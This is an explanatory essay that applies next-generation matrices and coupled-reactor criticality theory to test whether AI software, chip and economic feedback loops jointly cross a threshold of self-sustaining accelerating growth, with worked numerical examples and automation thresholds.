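# Coupled feedback loops in AI software, hardware and the economy: testing for a joint threshold with a next-generation matrix

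## How epidemics and reactors pass a threshold through links between groups

A feedback loop in AI development is a chain of effects through which an improvement in AI leads to further improvement in AI. Better AI can speed up research on AI software, research on chips, and the economic growth that pays for both. Each of these loops might be too weak to sustain itself alone, but together they might be strong enough because they feed one another. Epidemiologists worked out the mathematics of such joint thresholds for infections that pass between groups of people or between species, and reactor physicists did so for neutrons that pass between regions of a reactor core. Both use a table of non-negative numbers, which epidemiologists call the next-generation matrix, and test whether its largest eigenvalue, a single number calculated from the table, exceeds 1.

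### One group

The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of new cases that one typical infected person causes while infectious, in a population where everybody else is susceptible. In the simplest model, an infected person infects β others a day and recovers at a rate of γ a day, so the infection lasts 1/γ days on average and R₀ = β/γ. At 0.3 new cases a day for five days, R₀ is 1.5, and 100 cases lead to 150, then 225. At 0.16 a day over the same five days, R₀ is 0.8, and 100 cases lead to 80, then 64, and eventually none. *Why the Spectral Radius?* (Brouwer, 2022), an introduction for new modellers, gives real values from close to 1 for seasonal influenza to 12–18 for measles.

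Even with an R₀ of 0.8, an outbreak that starts with 100 cases produces 100 + 80 + 64 + … = 500 cases before it dies out, or 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 for each initial case. The factor 1/(1 − R₀) matters for links between groups because each of those cases could infect someone in another group.

Reactor physicists count neutrons in the same way. A neutron splits a nucleus, the fission releases more neutrons, and some of those split other nuclei. The University of Idaho's textbook chapter *Neutron multiplication factor* defines the multiplication factor k as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A reactor with k below 1 is subcritical and its chain reaction fades; at exactly 1 it is critical and the reaction sustains itself; above 1 it is supercritical and the reaction grows. The threshold is 1 for both k and the epidemic reproduction number because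 both already account for losses. Recovery shortens the time in which a patient can infect others, and a neutron that escapes from the core causes no fission.

### Several groups

With more than one group, "one typical infected person" no longer has an obvious meaning, since the number of new cases depends on who the person is. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990) dealt with this by recording the groups separately in a matrix, K, and defining R₀ as its dominant eigenvalue. The entry in row i and column j is the expected number of new cases in group i caused by one newly infected member of group j. Columns are sources and rows are destinations. Brouwer gives an example with adults and children:

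| | From one adult | From one child |
|---|---|---|
| New adult cases | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| New child cases | 0.14 | 1.72 |

An adult causes 1.72 cases in all and a child causes 2.56, so the number of cases in the next generation depends on the mix of adults and children in the present one. One mix keeps its proportions from one generation to the next. Two adults and one child infect four adults and two children, which is twice as many cases in the same ratio. Such a mix is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the factor of 2 is its eigenvalue.

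This matrix has a second eigenvalue, 1.3, whose eigenvector is three adults and minus one child. That vector can't describe a real population, but any starting mix is a sum of multiples of the two eigenvectors, and each part is multiplied by its own eigenvalue in each generation. For one adult and one child, the total number of cases in generation n is 2.4 × 2ⁿ − 0.4 × 1.3ⁿ. The total goes from 2 cases to 4.28 and then 8.92, so the growth factor is 2.14 in the first step, 2.09 in the second, and closer to 2 with every step after that. By the tenth generation, the second term amounts to about 5 cases in 2,450. The term with the largest eigenvalue dominates because its power grows fastest. If the largest eigenvalue is below 1, every term shrinks, whatever the starting mix.

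*Reproduction numbers and sub-threshold endemic equilibria for compartmental models of disease transmission* (van den Driessche and Watmough, 2002) derives the entries of the next-generation matrix from the rates in a model. One matrix, F, holds the rates at which infected members of each group cause new infections in each group. A second, V, holds the rates at which infected people recover, die or move from one stage of the disease to another. The inverse of V contains durations. Its entry (j, k) is the average time that someone who starts in state k spends in state j. The next-generation matrix is the product FV⁻¹, which is again a rate times a duration.

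In a hypothetical population with two groups, an infection in group 1 lasts five days and causes 0.16 new cases per day in group 1 and 0.06 in group 2. An infection in group 2 lasts ten days and causes 0.08 new cases per day in group 2 and 0.03 in group 1. Over its full course, each infection therefore causes 0.8 new cases in its own group and 0.3 in the other. The disease would die out in either group alone. But when the groups are linked and start with equal numbers of cases, the number in each group is multiplied by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 every generation, so the disease spreads.

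Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2009), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, prove that infections grow from one generation to the next, with a dominant eigenvalue above 1, if and only if they also grow in real time. In the invented example, they grow by about 1.4% a day. If every rate were ten times as high, growth would be ten times as fast but the matrix would be unchanged, so the eigenvalue shows whether infections grow or shrink, but not how fast.

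The modeller has to decide what counts as a new infection. A patient who passes from the latent stage to the infectious stage is the same patient, so that step belongs in V. Other cases are less clear, and *The Failure of R0*, a critical review of the concept, shows how much the choice can change R₀. Suppose a disease has new infections at a rate of 2 and removals at a rate of 1, so that R₀ = 2. Adding 5 to both rates, as if there were extra infections at birth and equally many extra deaths, leaves the course of the disease unchanged but lowers R₀ to 7/6, or about 1.17. If the infection rate is 0.5 instead, the same addition raises R₀ from 0.5 to 0.92. In both cases R₀ moves closer to 1 but never crosses it. An eigenvalue's distance from 1 therefore depends partly on how the modeller counts infections and removals, and only the side of 1 on which it falls is determined by the system itself.

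### Mosquitoes and people

Diseases such as dengue and malaria are the extreme case of dependence between groups. People infect mosquitoes and mosquitoes infect people, but in the standard models neither infects its own kind, so both diagonal entries of the matrix are zero. Anyone who studied transmission within each species separately would find none.

Suppose one infected person infects 6 mosquitoes and one infected mosquito infects, on average, half a person. One infected person then leads to 6 infected mosquitoes, which infect 3 people, who infect 18 mosquitoes, which infect 9 people. The number of infected people triples every two generations, so the average factor per generation is √3, about 1.73. In general, this factor is the dominant eigenvalue, which equals the square root of the product of the two links. Van den Driessche and Watmough explain that the square root arises because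 an infection takes two generations to return to the species it started from.

The disease spreads even though one of the two links is well below 1, because the threshold depends only on their product. If each infected person infected six mosquitoes, each of those mosquitoes would need to infect only about 0.17 people. Brouwer also considers the case in which mosquitoes are treated as only an intermediate stage in transmission between people. R₀ is then the product itself, 3 in this example, instead of its square root. The threshold is the same either way, because a number exceeds 1 exactly when its square root does.

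### Neutrons in groups and regions

The multiplication factor k averages over neutrons that behave very differently. Multi-group theory divides neutrons into groups by energy, with an equation balancing production and loss in each group, and k is an eigenvalue of the combined equations. For a uniform medium without edges, MIT's *22.05 Reactor Physics* interprets this eigenvalue as the ratio of total neutron production to total absorption. It also cautions that when the eigenvalue differs from 1, it describes an artificially balanced reactor and cannot be measured with an instrument.

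Physicists can also sort neutrons by location. The fission matrix, which *Analysis of Fission Matrix Databases using Temperature Profiles* (2026) applies to reactor simulations, divides the core into cells. Its entry (i, j) is the number of neutrons produced in cell i by one fission neutron born in cell j. The next-generation matrix has the same definition, with cases in place of neutrons and groups in place of cells. The fission matrix's dominant eigenvalue is the multiplication factor of the whole core, and the corresponding eigenvector shows how fissions are distributed across the cells.

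Robert Avery put the idea in its simplest form in 1958, in a theory of reactors made of a few coupled regions. He got there by physical reasoning, and Komata (1969), in *On the Derivation of Avery's Coupled Reactor Kinetics Equations*, later derived the equations formally from the diffusion of neutrons. For two regions the theory needs four numbers. Hussein, Bonin and Lewis (2013), in *Numerical Verification of the Theory of Coupled Reactors*, define k₁₁ as the average number of next-generation neutrons in region 1 that result from one neutron born in region 1, and k₂₂ likewise for region 2. The coupling coefficient k₂₁ counts those that arise in region 2 from a neutron born in region 1, and k₁₂ counts the reverse. The multiplication factor of the pair is the larger eigenvalue of the two-by-two matrix:

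k = ½ [ k₁₁ + k₂₂ + √( (k₁₁ − k₂₂)² + 4·k₁₂·k₂₁ ) ]

### When two subcritical units are jointly supercritical

Let both regions be subcritical alone, so that k₁₁ and k₂₂ are below 1. Write a = 1 − k₁₁ and b = 1 − k₂₂ for the two shortfalls. The formula gives a k above 1 exactly when the square root is larger than 2 − k₁₁ − k₂₂, which is a + b. Both sides are positive, so squaring them is safe, and k₁₁ − k₂₂ equals b − a. The requirement becomes

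(a − b)² + 4·k₁₂·k₂₁ > (a + b)²

and since (a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab, it reduces to

k₁₂·k₂₁ > (1 − k₁₁)(1 − k₂₂).

Two groups that are each below the threshold pass it together when the product of the links between them exceeds the product of their shortfalls, the amounts by which their self terms fall below 1. In the two invented groups above, with self terms of 0.8 and links of 0.3, the product of the links is 0.09, the product of the shortfalls is 0.04, and the eigenvalue is 1.1. Links of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same product and give the same eigenvalue. Links of 0.2 each way would put the pair exactly on the threshold.

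Following one neutron's descendants from region 1 to region 2 and back shows why the condition takes this form. The neutron starts a dying chain in region 1 that contains 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 neutrons in all. Each of the five produces 0.3 neutrons in region 2, which makes 1.5. Each of those starts its own dying chain of five, and each neutron in these chains produces 0.3 in region 1. The original neutron therefore leads to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 new neutrons in region 1, and any figure above 1 means growth. Self terms matter a good deal even when they are below 1, because they amplify whatever arrives through a link. With self terms of 0.5, the same links would return only 0.36 neutrons.

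The Deuterium Critical Assembly, a real research reactor with two regions, behaves this way. Hussein and colleagues quote reference values of 0.810 and 0.988 for the regions alone and 1.020 for the two together. Solving their formula for the links gives a product k₁₂·k₂₁ of about 0.0067, while the condition requires 0.0023. Links averaging about 0.08 each way are enough because one region alone is only 0.012 short of critical.

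Van den Driessche and Watmough show that the groups' reproduction numbers add up if how easily people catch a disease and how readily they pass it on act independently. Two groups at 0.6 then have a joint reproduction number of 1.2. Without any link between the groups, the joint number would be the larger of the two, here 0.6.

With three groups, testing each pair is not enough, because all three together can pass the threshold when no single group or pair does. *Observations Regarding the Construction of Multipoint Kinetics Models from Observational Data* (Howey, Valocchi and Price, 2026) uses a matrix for a civil sodium-cooled reactor divided into three similar regions. The self terms are 0.939, 0.918 and 0.919, and the six links between regions lie between 0.034 and 0.044. The whole core has an eigenvalue of about 1.003, which makes it very slightly supercritical. Removing the row and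 column of any one region leaves a pair with an eigenvalue of at most 0.97.

### What the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees

All of this relies on the Perron-Frobenius theorem, which is about matrices without negative entries. Oskar Perron proved it for strictly positive matrices in 1907, and Georg Frobenius gave it its full form in 1912 (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Perron-Frobenius theorem*). Birkhoff and Varga (1958), in *Reactor criticality and non-negative matrices*, used it to give the physicists' notion of criticality a rigorous basis.

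A non-negative matrix always has a real eigenvalue, zero or above, that no other eigenvalue exceeds in size. The mix of groups corresponding to it contains no negative amounts, so it could exist. If every group can affect every other, directly or through intermediaries, this is the only self-reproducing mix without negative amounts, and raising any entry of the matrix raises the dominant eigenvalue. Another eigenvalue can still equal the dominant one in size. The mosquito matrix, for example, has eigenvalues of +1.73 and −1.73, so its generations keep alternating between many mosquitoes and few people and never settle into fixed proportions.

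An extra link between groups therefore cannot lower the joint system's dominant eigenvalue below that of its strongest group, and it raises the eigenvalue only if it closes a circuit. In one of Brouwer's matrices, each type 1 infection produces 0.7 new type 1 cases and no type 2 cases, while each type 2 infection produces 0.8 type 2 cases and 0.4 type 1 cases. The dominant eigenvalue is 0.8 and the disease dies out, even though each type 2 infection causes 1.2 cases in total, because type 1 infections never lead back to type 2.

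The guarantee no longer holds if an entry is negative, meaning that activity in one group suppresses activity in another. With self terms of 0.8 and links of +0.3 and −0.3, the eigenvalues are complex with size 0.85, so activity swings back and forth as it fades.

An R₀ below 1 does not rule out every epidemic. The matrix entries describe only a small disturbance, such as a few cases in a population that is almost entirely susceptible. Van den Driessche and Watmough show that in some models, including a tuberculosis model in which repeated exposure speeds up the disease, an R₀ slightly below 1 protects only against small introductions. A larger introduction can push the system past a second threshold that the matrix does not capture, after which the infection grows even though R₀ is still below 1.

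## Writing the AI loops as a matrix

The first step in building a next-generation matrix is to choose its groups. Analysts of AI mostly choose technologies, because improving one technology can speed up research on another.

### Choosing the groups

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI develops better training algorithms, data and ways of refining a model after its main training, which lead to better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of firms such as NVIDIA (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print their circuits). Existing factories then make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do the work of making more chips, including mining the raw materials and building and running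 the factories.

The loops have very different generation times. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and refining it afterwards takes less. A new chip technology has to be fitted into factories, which then need many months to make a useful stock of chips, and building a new factory takes years.

Forethought expects AI to take over the work in the same order. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can watch their own staff work and generate the training data themselves. Chip research is also mostly desk work, but its tasks are more varied and checking a result requires a physical experiment. Much of the knowledge is also held by specialists outside the AI companies, who pass it from master to apprentice. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly. The early loops keep running when the later ones start, so the matrix gains nonzero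 entries as automation spreads.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a financial loop. More capable AI raises economic output, and part of that output pays for more data and computing hardware, which companies use to train models, test ideas and run AI researchers. "Output" can mean a country's GDP or the revenue of one AI company. If it means revenue, the loop is plainly running already, and it can speed up AI long before anybody notices an effect on GDP. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of loop in one model, in which research fields raise one another's productivity and higher output finances more research in all of them.

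Forethought calls its division into three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary" and shows how to divide them further. For example, factories can often start printing a new NVIDIA design immediately, whereas ASML's research has no effect until someone has built and installed new machines. The groups can also be research organisations, as in Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), where a link is an improvement that passes from one laboratory to another. Such a matrix can show whether sharing results pushes AI research as a whole past the threshold, but it has no row for chips.

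### How research turns into progress

The entries of the matrix depend on how quickly research improves a technology. Most economic models of AI progress adapt a formula from the economist Charles Jones (1995), the ideas production function:

Ȧ = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of a technology, Ȧ is its improvement per year and R is research effort. For software, Cunningham and colleagues define A as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability, so A doubles when reaching that level takes half as much computing power.

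The exponent λ is normally at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. With λ = 0.6, twice as much research effort produces about 1.5 times as much improvement. The exponent β measures diminishing returns, and its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the technology's growth rate, g = Ȧ/A:

g = R^λ · A^(−β)

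With β = 0.5, every doubling of the technology cuts its growth rate by about 29%, unless research effort rises to make up for it.

Suppose effort grows by 10% a year. The extra effort pushes the growth rate up by λ × 10% = 6% a year, and growing difficulty pulls it down by β × g. These effects balance when the technology grows by 12% a year. The technology therefore doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of research effort. This ratio is the returns to research, r = λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues point out that on such a steady path an analyst can estimate r from the two growth rates without knowing λ or β.

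A spillover is an effect of one field's progress on the speed of another's. Its size, φᵢⱼ, is the percentage by which progress in field i speeds up when technology j improves by 1%. In the formula, each spillover multiplies the right-hand side by Aⱼ to the power φᵢⱼ. Some spillovers come from shared knowledge. Others arise because better software amounts to more or better AI researchers, who can work on chips as well as software. A field can also have a spillover onto itself, φᵢᵢ, if its progress improves the AI that does its research.

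To calculate a spillover, Cunningham and colleagues draw each influence as an arrow with an elasticity, multiply the elasticities along every path between two technologies, and add up the paths. Suppose that 1% better algorithms make AI 1% more capable, that 1% more capable AI adds 0.5% to research effort, and that λ is 0.6. Software's spillover onto itself is then 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers the limiting case in which AI does all the research and the amount of AI labour rises in proportion to software efficiency. The spillover then equals λ itself. (Confusingly, that paper uses the letter r for the exponent that A ends up with, 1 + λ − β. With the numbers above, this is 1.1, while λ/β is 1.2.)

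### Deriving the matrix entry

Taking logarithms of the growth rate and differentiating with respect to time shows what makes a growth rate change. If human labour and all other outside inputs stay constant, the result for field i is

ġᵢ/gᵢ = φᵢ₁·g₁ + φᵢ₂·g₂ + … − βᵢ·gᵢ

The left side is the percentage change per year in the growth rate. On the right, each spillover raises the growth rate in proportion to how fast its source is advancing, and diminishing returns lower it in proportion to how fast the field itself is advancing. For a single field, this reduces to ġ/g = (φ − β)·g, so progress speeds up if the spillover φ exceeds β and slows down if φ is smaller.

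These two forces correspond to infection and recovery in an epidemic, and the matrix entry is again the first divided by the second, φᵢⱼ/βᵢ. Suppose software has a β of 0.5 and receives a spillover of 0.25 from chips. If chips become 1% better than they would otherwise have been, software research goes 0.25% faster and software moves ahead of its old path. New ideas then become harder to find, and the boost has worn off once software is 0.5% ahead, because 0.5% times a β of 0.5 cancels the 0.25%. The entry is therefore 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so a 1% improvement in chips leads to a 0.5% improvement in software.

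So the AI matrix multiplies percentage improvements, whereas the matrices used in epidemiology and reactor physics multiply cases and neutrons. Burtsev defines capability as the logarithm of the fall in cost of a fixed set of tasks, so equal steps in capability are equal percentage cuts in cost. Using percentages allows algorithms and chips to go in one table although they have no common unit. It also makes the result less sensitive to how an analyst measures capability. If an analyst replaces the software scale with its square, a 1% gain on the old scale becomes about 2% on the new one. The effects of other fields on software then double and the effects of software on other fields halve, which leaves the dominant eigenvalue unchanged.

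The AI matrix divides each spillover by the β of the field that receives it. A simple epidemic model with one infected state per group divides instead by the recovery rate of the group that the infection comes from. Both ways of writing the matrix give the same eigenvalue, because the product of the links around any circuit contains the β of each field in that circuit once. Coste, Sait and colleagues (2026) note the same equivalence for animal populations in *The Cohort Net Reproductive Rate*.

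Computing hardware fits the scheme even though people buy it rather than discover it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on hardware rises one-for-one with output. A stock twice as large needs twice the yearly spending to keep growing at the same rate, so hardware has a β of 1. Its entries in the matrix are therefore the percentages by which output rises when each technology or stock improves by 1%.

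### What the threshold separates

In an epidemic, the threshold separates decline from exponential growth. AI technologies can grow exponentially on either side of it, because human researchers and investors keep adding to them. In the AI matrix, crossing the threshold of 1 changes how the growth rate behaves.

| | Dominant eigenvalue below 1 | Dominant eigenvalue above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Cases fall towards zero | Cases grow exponentially |
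| AI loops, constant outside inputs | Technology improves at a falling rate | The growth rate keeps rising |
| AI loops, steadily growing outside inputs | The growth rate settles at a constant | The growth rate keeps rising |

A hypothetical field with λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and a spillover of 0.3 onto itself has a matrix entry of 0.6. If outside inputs raise research effort by 20% a year, the technology would grow by 24% a year without the feedback loop, but with the loop it settles at 60% a year, a steady rate that economists call balanced growth. The loop therefore multiplies growth by 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, the same factor by which a subcritical outbreak with a reproduction number of 0.6 multiplies its initial cases. If the outside inputs then stop growing, the technology still improves, but its growth rate halves to 30% in a little over eight years.

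If a second field with the same values exchanges spillovers of 0.25 with the first, each field's spillovers add up to 0.55, which exceeds its β of 0.5. Both growth rates then rise from 60% a year even with no growth in outside inputs, and they double to 120% in about 17 years. Taken literally, the equations reach infinity after 33 years. This hyperbolic growth depends on the formula's fixed exponents. Forethought's 2026 paper gives other equations in which growth accelerates forever without reaching infinity at any date.

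Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration in the same way, as a growth rate that rises with the level of technology while outside inputs stay fixed. Two of them explain the choice of term in a research note for METR (2026), which assesses the capabilities and risks of AI models. People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback from AI to AI research, feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or research without humans, so that term doesn't identify a threshold.

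Full automation alone isn't enough to cross the threshold. If AI does all software research and AI labour rises in proportion to software efficiency, the software entry equals r. If r is 0.8, progress slows even though the loop needs no human researchers.

A subcritical loop can still be important. In one of Burtsev's simulations, which use illustrative parameters, the reproduction number stays below 1 throughout, but feedback still brings a first capability milestone forward from year 24 to year 21 and a much harder one from year 96 to year 74. Conversely, more researchers or more money can speed up progress without changing the matrix, because the amount of outside effort does not appear in any of its entries.

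### One system, several matrices

For the two hypothetical fields, the matrix has self-feedback terms of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and links of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the dominant eigenvalue is 1.1. Burtsev writes the matrix in this form, with self-feedback on the diagonal.

Davidson and colleagues include self-feedback in β. A field's spillover onto itself and its diminishing returns are both proportional to its own growth, so one can subtract the spillover from the diminishing returns and use a net β, here 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The matrix then has zeros on its diagonal and links of 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, and its dominant eigenvalue is also 1.25.

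Cunningham and colleagues use a matrix of elasticities. Each entry is the percentage by which the yearly improvement Ȧ in one technology rises when the same or another technology improves by 1%. The off-diagonal entries are the spillovers themselves, 0.25. The diagonal entries are 1 − β + φ = 0.8, because a better technology also gives researchers a higher level to build on. The dominant eigenvalue is 1.05.

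| Form of the matrix | Self term | Link | Eigenvalue | Eigenvalue if the spillovers between fields fall to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-feedback on the diagonal | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-feedback folded into β | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Elasticities of yearly improvement | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

All the forms agree on whether the system is above or below 1. For two fields, this follows from the condition for coupled reactors, that the product of the links must exceed the product of the shortfalls. Dividing each link by the shortfall of the field that receives it gives the folded links, whose product must exceed 1. With zeros on the diagonal, as in the mosquito matrix, the eigenvalue is the square root of that product.

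The gap can be much wider than in this example. With self terms of 0.9 and links of 0.2, the eigenvalue is still 1.1 if self-feedback stays on the diagonal, but folding raises it to 2. Folding works only while every self term is below 1. A field with a self term above 1 would have a negative net β, but it needs no joint test because it accelerates on its own.

Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange their condition into a sum of separate loops, which is easier to read than an eigenvalue. Suppose software has the same values as the first hypothetical field. Suppose also that making AI 1% more capable raises output by 0.3%, that 1% more training hardware and data raise capability by 1%, and that 1% more hardware for running experiments and AI researchers speeds up software research by 0.5%. The software loop contributes 0.6, the loop through training hardware and data 0.3, and the loop through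 research hardware another 0.3. The total is 1.2, so the loops together pass the threshold, though none does alone. The elasticity matrix for the same system has an eigenvalue of 1.1.

Biologists have the same problem, because the value of R₀ depends on which events a modeller counts as reproduction, as Cushing and Diekmann show in *The many guises of R0 (a didactic note)* (2016). Coste and colleagues define a reproduction number for individuals born or infected at the same time, which is easier to observe than one for a whole generation. Its value can differ from R₀, but they prove that it has the same threshold. Epidemiologists can use biology to decide what to count, since an infection is a recognisable event, but AI research has no comparable event to determine whether software that helps to improve software is a new "case" or only slows the onset of diminishing returns.

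An eigenvalue of 1.1 is therefore a poor guide to how far a system is from the threshold unless the analyst states the form. It is safer to quote how much a named quantity would have to change for the system to reach the threshold. In every row of the table, the two hypothetical fields would fall back to the threshold if the spillovers between them shrank by 20%, from 0.25 to 0.20.

### Errors in setting up the matrix

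Published estimates of β may already include self-feedback, which makes it easy to count the same effect twice. If programmers were using better software to write software during the period the data cover, the measured β is a net value. If an analyst takes the net value of 0.2 for the first hypothetical field and then adds the self-feedback of 0.3 as a diagonal entry, the entry is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and a subcritical loop looks as if it could accelerate alone.

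The same error can occur with hardware. A chip that robots make and an AI company buys with its revenue belongs to both the chip production loop and the economic loop, but it should be counted only once. A chip also can't train a model and run an experiment in the same hour. Cunningham and colleagues therefore keep separate stocks of hardware for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers.

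Leaving out a link, by contrast, can only lower the eigenvalue or leave it unchanged, as long as no entry is negative. A model of software alone can therefore miss an acceleration that runs through chips or revenue. But analysts can also put in links that don't exist. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI that became much better at optimising code and at little else would strengthen the software loop and do almost nothing for the economic one, but a matrix with a single row for "AI capability" would show both loops strengthening.

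Mixing stocks with flows can put the calculated eigenvalue on the wrong side of 1. The level of a technology is a stock and its yearly improvement is a flow, and Cunningham and colleagues use a separate symbol in their diagrams for the step from one to the other. In the hypothetical fields, the self term is 0.6 as the response of the stock and 0.8 as the response of the flow. With spillovers of 0.15 between the fields, the links are 0.3 in stock terms and the true eigenvalue is 0.9. An analyst who combined those links with the flow figure of 0.8 would get 1.1 and wrongly conclude that progress was about to accelerate.

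## Calculating whether the loops are jointly above the threshold

The dominant eigenvalue of the matrix that represents the loops shows whether they are jointly above the threshold. Davidson and colleagues work this out for two research fields, then for any number of fields, and then for the economy that finances them. In the version they fit to data, the eigenvalue is a sum with one term for each loop.

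### Two research fields

Suppose that the only fields are software (S) and hardware (H), and that the β of each field is a net value that already includes its self-feedback. The spillover from hardware to software is φS, and the spillover from software to hardware is φH. If human labour and other outside inputs stay constant, growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, when

βS·βH < φS·φH

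With hypothetical values of βS = 1, βH = 0.2, φS = 0.4 and φH = 0.6, the product of the spillovers (0.24) exceeds the product of the diminishing returns (0.2), so growth is explosive. A 1% improvement in software eventually makes hardware 0.6/0.2 = 3% better, which in turn makes software 3 × 0.4/1 = 1.2% better. That is more than the original 1%, even though the spillover into software, φS, is less than half of βS. If φH were 0.4, the resulting improvement in software would be only 0.8%, and both fields would slow down.

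The growth rates show why the joint threshold depends on the product. With the first set of values, software speeds up whenever the ratio of hardware's growth rate to software's is above 2.5, because at 2.5 the spillover of 0.4 × 2.5 cancels software's β of 1. Hardware speeds up whenever the ratio is below 3. Between 2.5 and 3, both fields speed up, and the ratio stays in this range. At 3, hardware's growth rate stops rising while software's still rises, which pushes the ratio back down. At 2.5, software's growth rate stops rising while hardware's still rises, which pushes the ratio back up. The range exists only because βS/φS, which is 2.5, is smaller than φH/βH, which is 3, and this is the same condition as above.

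### Any number of fields

With more fields, there are too many circuits to check one at a time, so the test uses the dominant eigenvalue of the whole matrix. The corresponding eigenvector is a set of growth rates, one for each field. If the fields grow at these rates and the eigenvalue is 1.1, spillovers exceed diminishing returns by 10% in every field, so every growth rate rises. If the eigenvalue is 0.9, spillovers are 10% smaller than diminishing returns in every field, so every growth rate falls.

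This gives three regimes. Below 1, growth is balanced as long as outside inputs grow steadily. Above 1, growth is hyperbolic and the model reaches infinity at a finite date, which economists call a singularity. At exactly 1, the fields can grow exponentially forever with no increase in human labour. If human labour does increase, the growth rate rises without limit, but the model doesn't reach infinity at any date. A real system is unlikely to sit at exactly 1.

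### Adding the economy

Davidson and colleagues represent the feedback through economic output with a second matrix, add it to the spillover matrix, and apply the same test to the sum.

Two hypothetical fields from the previous section, with self terms of 0.6 and links of 0.3, have an eigenvalue of 0.9. Suppose that a 1% improvement in either technology eventually raises output by 0.1%, and that 1% more output pays for 0.5% more research effort in each field. With a λ of 0.6, the improvement speeds up research in each field by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03%, and dividing by a β of 0.5 gives 0.06. Adding 0.06 to every entry raises the self terms to 0.66, the links to 0.36 and the eigenvalue to 1.02. The economic matrix has an eigenvalue of only 0.12 by itself, but adding it puts the fields above the threshold of 1 because they were already close to it.

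In this example the two eigenvalues add up to the joint eigenvalue because both matrices have the same eigenvector. In general they don't, and testing the matrices separately can miss a loop that runs partly through each. Suppose better software speeds up chip research, with an entry of 1.5, but better chips don't directly speed up software research. The technological matrix then has no circuit, and its eigenvalue is 0. Suppose also that better chips raise output, which pays for software research, with an entry of 0.8, and there are no other economic effects. The economic matrix then also has an eigenvalue of 0. Together the two effects form a circuit with a strength of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and the joint eigenvalue is √1.2, about 1.1.

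### Four loops through AI labour

The version of the model that the authors fit to data has a simpler structure. Its central quantity is AI labour, the amount of work that AI can do. It equals the efficiency of AI software, times the performance of hardware per dollar, times the value of the hardware that the economy has bought. AI labour does a share of the tasks in each of four activities:

- software research (share fS)
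- hardware research (fH)
- research on all other technology, which raises productivity in the economy generally (fA)
- the production of goods and services (fY)

People do the remaining tasks. The model combines the two kinds of labour with a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which total labour is AI labour to the power f times human labour to the power 1 − f. A 1% increase in AI labour therefore raises total labour by f%.

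We can find the threshold by tracing the effects of a 1% rise in AI labour through each activity until they return as more AI labour.

Effort in software research rises by fS%, which eventually improves software by fS·rS%, where rS is the returns to research, λ/β. More efficient software provides proportionally more AI labour, so this loop raises AI labour by fS·rS%. Hardware research works the same way. Better chips provide more AI labour for the same money, and this loop raises AI labour by fH·rH%.

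The other two loops run through output, and both depend on how the economy reinvests. Output that goes into ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, raises output again. A 1% increase in output eventually leads to 1% more capital. If capital's share of production, α, is 0.4, this adds 0.4% to output, which leads to another 0.16%, and so on. Including the initial 1%, the total increase is 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67%. Reinvestment therefore multiplies any initial gain in output by 1/(1 − α), just as an outbreak with a reproduction number of 0.4 multiplies its initial cases.

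In production, 1% more AI labour has the same effect as fY% more labour. Labour's share in production is 1 − α, so output at first rises by (1 − α)·fY%. Reinvestment multiplies this by 1/(1 − α), so output eventually rises by fY%. If the economy spends a constant share of output on AI hardware, the hardware stock and AI labour also rise by fY%.

In general research, effort rises by fA% and productivity by fA·rA%. Output at first also rises by fA·rA%, because higher productivity makes both capital and labour more effective. Reinvestment then raises the gain to fA·rA/(1 − α)%, and AI labour again rises in proportion.

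If these returns add up to more than the original 1%, the next round is larger than the last. The condition for explosive growth is therefore

fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1 − α) > 1

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues express the same threshold in terms of money. Growth is explosive if each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. Checking this requires only labour's share of output, the returns to research in each field and the share of tasks AI does in each activity.

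### How much automation the threshold requires

The authors set rS at about 1, rH at 5, rA at 0.32 and labour's share at 0.6, using published estimates of research productivity for the three values of r. In other words, when cumulative research effort doubles, software doubles once and hardware doubles five times, while general productivity rises by about 25%. These are the resulting thresholds:

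| Where AI does part of the work | Share of tasks needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| All research and production | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | about 100% |

The first figure is 1 divided by the sum of the strengths that the four loops would have with full automation. These strengths are 1 for production, 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32/0.6 = 0.53 for general research. They add up to 7.53, and 1/7.53 is about 13%.

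Hardware research accounts for two thirds of that total. Automating a task there has five times the effect of automating one in production, and more than nine times the effect of automating one in general research. The low threshold therefore depends mainly on rH. If rH were 2.5 instead of 5, the uniform threshold would rise from 13% to 20%. If AI did no hardware research, it would have to do about 39% of the work everywhere else to reach the threshold.

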